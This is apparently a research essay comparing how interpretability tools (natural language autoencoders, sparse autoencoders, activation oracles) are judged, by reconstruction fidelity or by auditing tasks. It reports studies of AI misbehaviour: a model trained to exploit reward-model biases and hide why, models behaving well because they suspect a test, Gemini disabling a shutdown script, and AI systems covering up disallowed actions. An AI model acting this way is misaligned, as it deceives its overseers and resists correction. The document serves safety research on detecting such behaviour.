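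Two smaller experiments kept the target model fixed. The researchers had been applying a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward. When they removed it in informal tests, training was slower and one group of scores fell slightly, but writing quality and coherence improved substantially at the same FVE. Comparing the two versions by FVE alone would not have shown this difference.

The other experiment turned Opus 4.6 verbalizers into activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Verbalizers were better starting points than a copy of Opus 4.6 without verbalizer training. But more reconstruction training did not steadily improve the oracles, and the warm-start checkpoint sometimes beat later ones. Training a model to reproduce the words that came before an activation, which involves no activation reconstruction, often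 worked as well and took less compute.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found a less favorable pattern. As FVE rose, the explanations again became more informative, but false claims and writing defects also became more common. A combined index of false claims and writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. Much of the rise in this index probably came from writing defects, because the share of claims without support in the text rose by at most 11 percentage points. The correlations are also only associations within one method.

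In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text did not support 76–93% of the explanations' claims. Yet a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. Explanations can evidently be useful even when they are mostly wrong. The count may also be too harsh for auditing, because a correct claim about something the model is planning but hasn't written would count as unsupported, and such claims are the main reason to use an NLA.

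### The reward-model-bias audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in a full audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained it further to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

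The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the target's training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on generic text that didn't include the invented study. To win, the agent had to establish that the target had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the target's odd behaviors.

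Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response and found explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

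NLAs also raised win rates for agents that could search all of the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the pretraining text, because those agents usually searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them.

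The two tools probably had similar fidelity, so fidelity is unlikely to explain the NLA's success. NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6–0.8, while the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on an earlier Claude model explained at least 65% of the variance. The NLA had a different advantage because its verbalizer started as a copy of the target and so already contained information about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues believe that NLA training drew out this information. That is useful in an audit, but it means some of the verbalizer's statements may come from its earlier training rather than from the activation.

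The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. FVE measures how well an NLA reconstructs the activations at its own layer, so it can't show whether that layer contains what the auditor needs. At the earlier layer, mentions of reward models spiked about halfway through training rather than rising steadily, for reasons the researchers don't understand.

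Researchers could repeat the audit with several checkpoints of one NLA to see whether the win rate rises with FVE. Because win rates are low, this would take many audits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 12% and 6%, researchers would need about 360 audits with each checkpoint. To test whether FVE also predicts the win rate across training methods, they would need NLAs trained in different ways.

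### NLAs that started from false descriptions

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a 2026 replication on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, which Lek and colleagues also cite. The experimenters trained two NLAs with Anthropic's released code, changing only the descriptions in the warm start. Claude described each text as well as it could for one NLA and wrote related but false statements for the other. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude claimed that the art form came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

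The experimenters then ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each claim was true of the text. They call true claims "plausible", because a claim can be true of the text without describing what the model was computing.

| Warm-start descriptions | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
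| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same fidelity, but the first made about eleven times as many plausible claims. The more truthful NLA did have the higher FVE, so FVE ranked the two correctly. However, nobody would notice a problem from a gap of 0.02. In a follow-up, a second NLA with an ordinary warm start reached an FVE of only 0.67, so two ordinary runs can differ by at least that much.

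The changes during training are also worrying. In the NLA with the honest start, plausibility fell by almost two-thirds as fidelity rose. This resembles the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the true outcome. In the other NLA, plausibility rose along with fidelity but stayed below 1%.

A third NLA helps explain what reconstruction training removes. Its warm-start descriptions all ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information and took up space in an explanation limited to 150 tokens. Training doesn't necessarily remove false statements that change with the activation. If a verbalizer always described texts about dogs as being about cats, and texts about cats as being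 about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and the error would be as low as with true descriptions.

The experimenters suggest another reason for the similar FVE. Even when told to say only false things, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and the paragraph about the last token contributes most to the reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Another, which started by trying to quote the last 64 tokens, also reached 0.67, though it wrote explanations in a completely different style. Many kinds of text can therefore lead to about the same fidelity.

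This is still a small experiment on one fairly old model, with a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used and apparently one run for most conditions. The experimenters measured how often another language model judged claims about the text to be true, not whether an audit succeeded. An auditor who reads explanations for their general theme might do well even if most details are wrong. The experimenters report that about 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. Its claims were true far more often than those of either of their own NLAs, despite its lower FVE of 0.61, but comparing such different models has the same weakness as Anthropic's own comparison.

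### Why false details cost so little

Reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this differs from testing whether the explanation describes the activation correctly. A wrong description scores as well as a correct one if it leads the reconstructor to the right region.

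*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to judge which of two explanations better fitted an activation. When one explanation came from a different conversation, the reconstructor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the second explanation was the original with one claim changed, such as from trademark law to copyright law, the reconstructor chose the original only 60.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, based on 35 conversations, was 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

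Before any changes to the explanation, the reconstruction was about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one claim added an average of 0.06 degrees, which raises the squared error by about 0.5%. Lightly rewording the explanation without changing its meaning added 1.78 degrees, which raises the squared error by about 17%. The training reward would therefore fall about 30 times as much for a harmless rewording as for a new falsehood. Using an explanation from another conversation added almost 24 degrees and roughly quadrupled the squared error.

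Denamganaï had to treat the NLA's own explanation as the true one. That is doubtful, because Lek and colleagues found no support in the text for 93% of the claims that Anthropic's NLA produced for the same model. Many of his comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result toward 50%. The small change in angle doesn't depend on this assumption, since it shows that changing a single detail barely affects the reconstruction, whether or not the original detail was true.

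Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The test misses many real cases, since it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing by that rate would raise the 2% to about 7%, which is still low. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the general subject. The activations may not contain the missing details, in which case the verbalizer has to guess them and a more accurate reconstructor would not help.

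Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found weak evidence in the other direction, since removing true claims from Opus 4.6 explanations hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones. The effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims repeated across neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true, and the researchers give more weight to repeated claims and broad themes when they read explanations.

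A more serious possibility is that the verbalizer and reconstructor develop a private code, in which words carry information that a human reader wouldn't guess. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial data sets where he knew the true content of every activation. There is little sign of them in real NLAs so far. Paraphrasing Claude's explanations or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and Denamganaï's rewordings also did little damage compared with swapping in an explanation from another conversation.

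If the reward is part of the problem, changing it should help. Lek and colleagues point out that an explanation can narrow down the possibilities without improving the best reconstruction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, so the best reconstruction and the reward stay the same. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the explanation "horizontal" lets the reconstructor rule out "up".

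The table compares the two rewards. The classification score is a language model's accuracy when it answers questions about the text using only the explanation.

| Model | Reward | Classification | Claims without support | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reconstruction | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Reconstruction | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
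| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Reconstruction | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA explanations were about as informative as the others and had fewer faults. They were slightly worse for predicting whether the Qwen and Apertus models would answer or refuse a request, and slightly better for Gemma. Most of their claims were still unsupported. This is unsurprising because the new reward doesn't check claims against the text either.

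### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

Anthropic's best evidence that NLA explanations contain real information about a model's state concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Some models state this suspicion in their written reasoning, but others may suspect a test without saying so.

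Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the Opus 4.6 NLA to 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted the model as aware of being tested in a response if any of the 50 explanations indicated a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, although it never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data.

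Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so the researchers changed the situation in ways that should make suspicion stronger or weaker:

- Tests and real use: the measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. It was 4% on Anthropic's internal coding sessions, where both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations.
- Steering: adding a direction for evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six.
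- Realism: Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the measurement. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results are hard to explain if the explanations are simply made up. They also show that an NLA can get a theme right while getting many details wrong, and the theme is what matters for this purpose. The percentages themselves are less reliable. If one explanation in 1,000 were a false alarm, and the alarms were independent, false alarms alone would mark about 5% of responses as aware when 50 tokens are checked and 18% when 200 are checked. The method also underestimated awareness on a blackmail test, where the model openly mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected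 it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare situations.

The experiments used a single NLA, so they support the use of NLAs but don't show that higher fidelity makes them better. It would be more informative to run the same manipulations on the two Qwen NLAs, one with an honest start and one with a false start. If only the one with the honest start responded correctly, the two would differ in a way that matters for safety despite their near-equal FVE. If both responded correctly, false details would be less of a concern.

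### Benchmarks that compare auditing tools

*AuditBench* appeared in February 2026, before Anthropic's NLAs, but it compares SAEs with tools that don't reconstruct activations. With plain chat alone, the investigating agent identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the best tools didn't look inside the model at all. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's responses:

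| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion without a chat format, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Asking the target to write the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answer for it, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Among the tools that use activations, activation oracles were one of the two strongest and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. Researchers train these oracles to answer questions correctly, so reconstruction fidelity doesn't apply to them. SAEs helped in individual cases. For example, the agent discovered that one target was skeptical of AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 without one and 14 of 16 with the activation oracle.

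Whether the five tools that use activations helped depended on how the developers had trained the target. On targets that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3–4 points. A metric validated on targets with the milder training might therefore not predict success on those with the stronger training.

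The agents also limited the success rate. On a target that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed latents about competitive programming, a relevant clue, but the agents kept asking general coding questions and missed the behavior. An SAE with higher fidelity would not have fixed that. Such failures also make it harder to test whether fidelity predicts success, because differences between tools may not show up in the success rate until agents learn to use the tools well.

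*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) tested NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs on behaviors that nobody had implanted. The paper's system, CHIVE, searches ordinary conversations for surprising responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

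The researchers then gave an AI agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behavior. On 1,294 such questions about Gemma, adding the NLA lowered the agent's AUROC by 0.012, and adding either the activation oracle or the SAE lowered it by 0.005. None of these changes was statistically significant. The result was the same with other agents, more tool calls and a second target model.

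No tool helped, so we can't tell from this benchmark whether better fidelity would. Karvonen and colleagues suggest why earlier audits had different results. Narrow training to implant a behavior tends to leave traces that look out of place, such as a mention of reward models in a conversation about recipes, and an auditor can look for them. A natural behavior usually depends on something already in the prompt. The NLA explanations mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior in most cases, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

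Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs contributed to Anthropic's own investigations. In the best-known case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues described this behavior and three others from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses at each cause. The right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every behavior. An investigator still has to find out which guess is right, and in CHIVE the NLA didn't measurably help with that.

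## Should tools be judged by fidelity or by tasks?

Experiments on detection, steering and auditing give developers little reason to choose an SAE by its fidelity score. Some researchers conclude that tools should be judged by their results on tasks. Others reply that every task tests for something a person has already thought of, while the most dangerous thing inside a model may be one nobody has. If so, a tool that accounts for more of the activation could be better even when it scores no higher on current benchmarks.

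### The case for tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made the most detailed case for judging tools by tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from a goal that matters for safety, which they call a North Star. They suggest measuring progress with a proxy task, a problem on today's models that gives objective feedback. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only where those fail.

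This advice rests partly on the premise that interpretability researchers easily fool themselves. The team had expected probes on a few SAE latents to generalize better than ordinary probes, and learned otherwise only by testing them. The advice also rests on the premise that nobody knows how to tell from a fidelity score what an SAE can do. Perfect reconstruction would be extremely useful but seems unrealistic, and the team could not say what a smaller but nonzero error meant. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now believes it would have learned faster from proxy tasks than from plots of fidelity against sparsity.

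Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple steering, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions. The example shows that interpretability can help with a real safety problem, but the 8% figure can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows how often the model would misbehave if it believed the situation was real. The steering may also have changed more than the model's awareness of the test.

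Another case shows why baselines matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Reading the reasoning and changing the prompt made an elaborate study of the model's activations unnecessary.

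In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved part of the way toward this position. The team had mainly sought to fully understand neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

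However, the team still does basic research on how models think and generalize, and a team can choose urgent problems without letting task scores guide each step. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. The two teams' decisions show what they consider worth working on, but they are weaker evidence about which metric predicts a useful tool.

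### The case for coverage

The hope that interpretability would reveal unforeseen dangers is older than the use of SAEs on language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early paper by Elhage and colleagues, who wanted to reverse-engineer language models partly to identify new safety problems. A labeled dataset can't identify new problems, because someone has to think of a concept before labeling examples of it.

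Rare behavior is hard to test for, even when people have thought of it. If an AI agent does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 test runs will include no example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, therefore wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the structure of what the model has learned. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains that such an estimate would not require observing a failure.

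Coverage also determines how reassuring it is when a tool finds nothing. Nanda, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), was optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but added that "failure to do so tells us little". Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and that a tool never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2% if the tool would reveal 80% of such objectives, but only to about 8% if it would reveal 20%. Tests on known objectives can supply these detection rates only for similar ones. Coverage matters much less when a tool does find something, because investigators can check the finding by other means.

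*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working on future models. It compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows a programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Printing a few values at a time gives only a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture.

This supports reconstruction scores only if they measure coverage. Researchers have often assumed that they do, at least roughly. In the dialogue *How Useful Is Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2023), one participant reasons that current methods explain little of models' performance and so are probably far from useful.

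### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

The coverage argument fits where SAEs have worked. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts nobody specified, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. In most probing and steering tests, the researcher names the concept first. *AxBench*, for example, tests detection of 500 named concepts, and four simpler methods beat the SAE, including one that just asked a language model whether the concept was present.

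SAEs have done better on open questions. Movva and colleagues asked what makes people engage with a news headline. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that summarize whole texts, and selected the latents that predicted engagement. A language model then described each of those latents, and they used the descriptions as hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful. In another study, Movva and colleagues used SAEs on data about people's preferences between AI responses, and found that people often preferred toxic ones.

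Peng and colleagues' other main example concerns a model's internal workings. A language model had written "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and a latent for "rabbit" was active before it started the next, rhyming line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme in advance, and further experiments confirmed it. The latent was found with a method closely related to SAEs.

Unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery because once an SAE has turned up a concept, researchers can check it without the SAE. They can label headlines for the concept directly and see whether it predicts engagement. A latent that misses half the examples of its concept can still lead researchers to a good hypothesis, but it makes a poor detector. Later checks won't turn up concepts that are missing from the dictionary, so coverage may matter more for discovery than for detection.

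These studies compare SAEs with other methods or describe individual findings, so they don't show that SAEs with higher fidelity discover more. Audits for hidden objectives are also searches for something unknown, but SAEs gave investigators little help in *AuditBench* and did not reliably help in Anthropic's audit of the model trained to exploit reward-model biases. Nanda and colleagues do credit SAEs with helping to extract a hidden goal in another study, and with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. So the distinction explains many of the results, but an SAE may still miss something important that investigators don't know to look for.

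### Does reconstruction measure coverage?

An SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. Suppose a model has 10,000 orthogonal, independent features that are equally strong when active. The most common fires on 10% of tokens, the second on 5%, the third on 3.3%, and so on in proportion to 1/rank. An SAE that reproduces the most common features exactly and omits the rest would score as follows.

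| Variance explained | Features captured | Features missed |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | about 3,800 | about 6,200 |
| 99% | about 9,100 | about 900 |

Prediction loss has a similar weakness. Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE might capture only 50% or even 10% of a model's features and still raise the model's loss by only a small fraction of a unit. He reasonably argued that small increases in loss should therefore be taken more seriously, but developers still can't infer the share of missing features from the loss.

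An adequate measure of coverage would need to give more weight to rare directions with serious consequences. Mean squared error weights directions by size and frequency. KL divergence reflects the effect on the model's predictions, but averaging over ordinary text still hides a feature that almost never fires. Decoder-preserving SAEs can protect particular readouts, but only if someone already knows which ones to choose.

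Developers might be able to weight some errors by importance without using labels. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behavior. Developers could use such connections to count errors more heavily where they are likely to affect what the model does. They could also report the largest errors on individual tokens alongside the average. Both methods could still miss a dangerous feature, which may have no strong connections to ordinary behavior and, if it is weak, may not produce a large error when left out.

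Coverage also requires that people understand what the tool has captured. In a reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao proposed also judging SAEs by whether researchers can explain exactly when each latent fires. *An Ambitious Vision* describes a way to combine this with reconstruction. Researchers predict each feature's strength from its written explanation alone, put the predicted values into the model, and measure how much its performance drops. A wrong explanation lowers this score but has no effect on ordinary reconstruction.

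This is a much better fidelity test for safety purposes, though it still averages over text and is very hard to pass. According to the essay, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics of this general kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The essay describes this as room for progress. A commenter doubts the goal is attainable, because a fully reliable answer to one question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

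Researchers could also stop reconstructing activations. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study a model's own neurons directly. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If he is right, there is no reconstruction error to reduce, and tools would differ in how well they explain neurons and circuits. But a count of neurons has the same problem as an average over tokens, because the few percent not yet understood could include the ones that matter most. Cammarata also cautions that the figures depend on the chosen thresholds.

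### Models trained to misbehave are surrogates too

Task scores are also a surrogate for usefulness on real safety problems. To have a known answer to check against, researchers often train a model to misbehave and then test whether a tool exposes the misbehavior. They have to assume that a tool that works on planted misbehavior will also work on misbehavior that nobody planted.

Nanda and colleagues hold work on specially constructed models to a higher standard because it is easy to end up studying quirks that don't generalize. Yet one of their examples of a good proxy task is an auditing game in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to find it. *AuditBench* provides some experimental support for their concern, since tools that read activations helped when the target was trained in some ways but not in others. CHIVE suggests that narrow training may leave traces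 that natural behavior lacks.

Choosing tools by their scores can make the mismatch worse. Nanda and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

A high benchmark score can overstate how useful a tool is. Suppose 100 candidate tools differ in general skill at exposing misbehavior and, independently, in how well they suit the quirks of the test models. Each tool's score is the sum of these two parts, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring tool will be about 3.5 points above the mean, of which 1.8 points are general skill. If the part due to quirks has a standard deviation of 3 instead, the top score rises to about 7.9 points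 above the mean, but only 0.8 points are general skill, less than half as much as before. Choosing by fidelity carries the same risk, because a tool can score well by capturing features that are easy to reconstruct, whether or not they help expose misbehavior.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, objects that the approach never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its goal. Nanda and colleagues do recommend regularly asking how the proxy and the goal could diverge and what happens on different data. This advice is sensible, but it depends on the researchers' imagination, and labeled tasks have the same limitation according to the coverage argument.

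Real misbehavior would provide a better check. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Researchers could run several tools on records of such incidents and see whether the tools rank in the same order as they do on trained test models. However, the incidents are not a representative sample because they include only misbehavior that was detected, so a tool that does well on them may still miss misbehavior that is better hidden. The model's reasons are also uncertain, which makes it harder to judge whether a tool's explanation is correct than when researchers planted the objective.

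### What should change each side's mind

Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complex method, including one from ambitious reverse engineering, if it verifiably worked on an important proxy task. A tool selected for fidelity would meet this condition if it then beat prompting, probes and simple steering on such a task. NLAs come close, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them mainly to reconstruct activations, and the trained NLAs helped in an audit. But a training objective that produces a useful tool can still be a poor way to choose between two finished tools.

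The case for pursuing full understanding would weaken if scores on strict metrics stayed at zero despite years of work, or if they improved while investigators got no better at finding what is hidden in a model. *An Ambitious Vision* concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

One experiment could test both positions. Researchers could collect 100 concepts that rarely occur in ordinary text, show developers 50 of them and keep the other 50 secret. One developer would choose the SAE with the highest fidelity at a given L0, and another would choose from the same large set of SAEs the one that performed best on the 50 known concepts. The researchers would then compare the two SAEs on the secret concepts, and repeat the exercise with other models and other sets of SAEs. If the SAE chosen for fidelity usually performed better, known tasks would be too narrow a guide.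 If the SAE chosen on the known concepts usually performed better, fidelity could no longer be defended as the safer basis for choosing SAEs when future tasks are unknown.

Somebody would still have thought of the secret concepts. The researchers could get closer to the real problem by fixing both choices in advance and waiting for incidents that surprised everyone.
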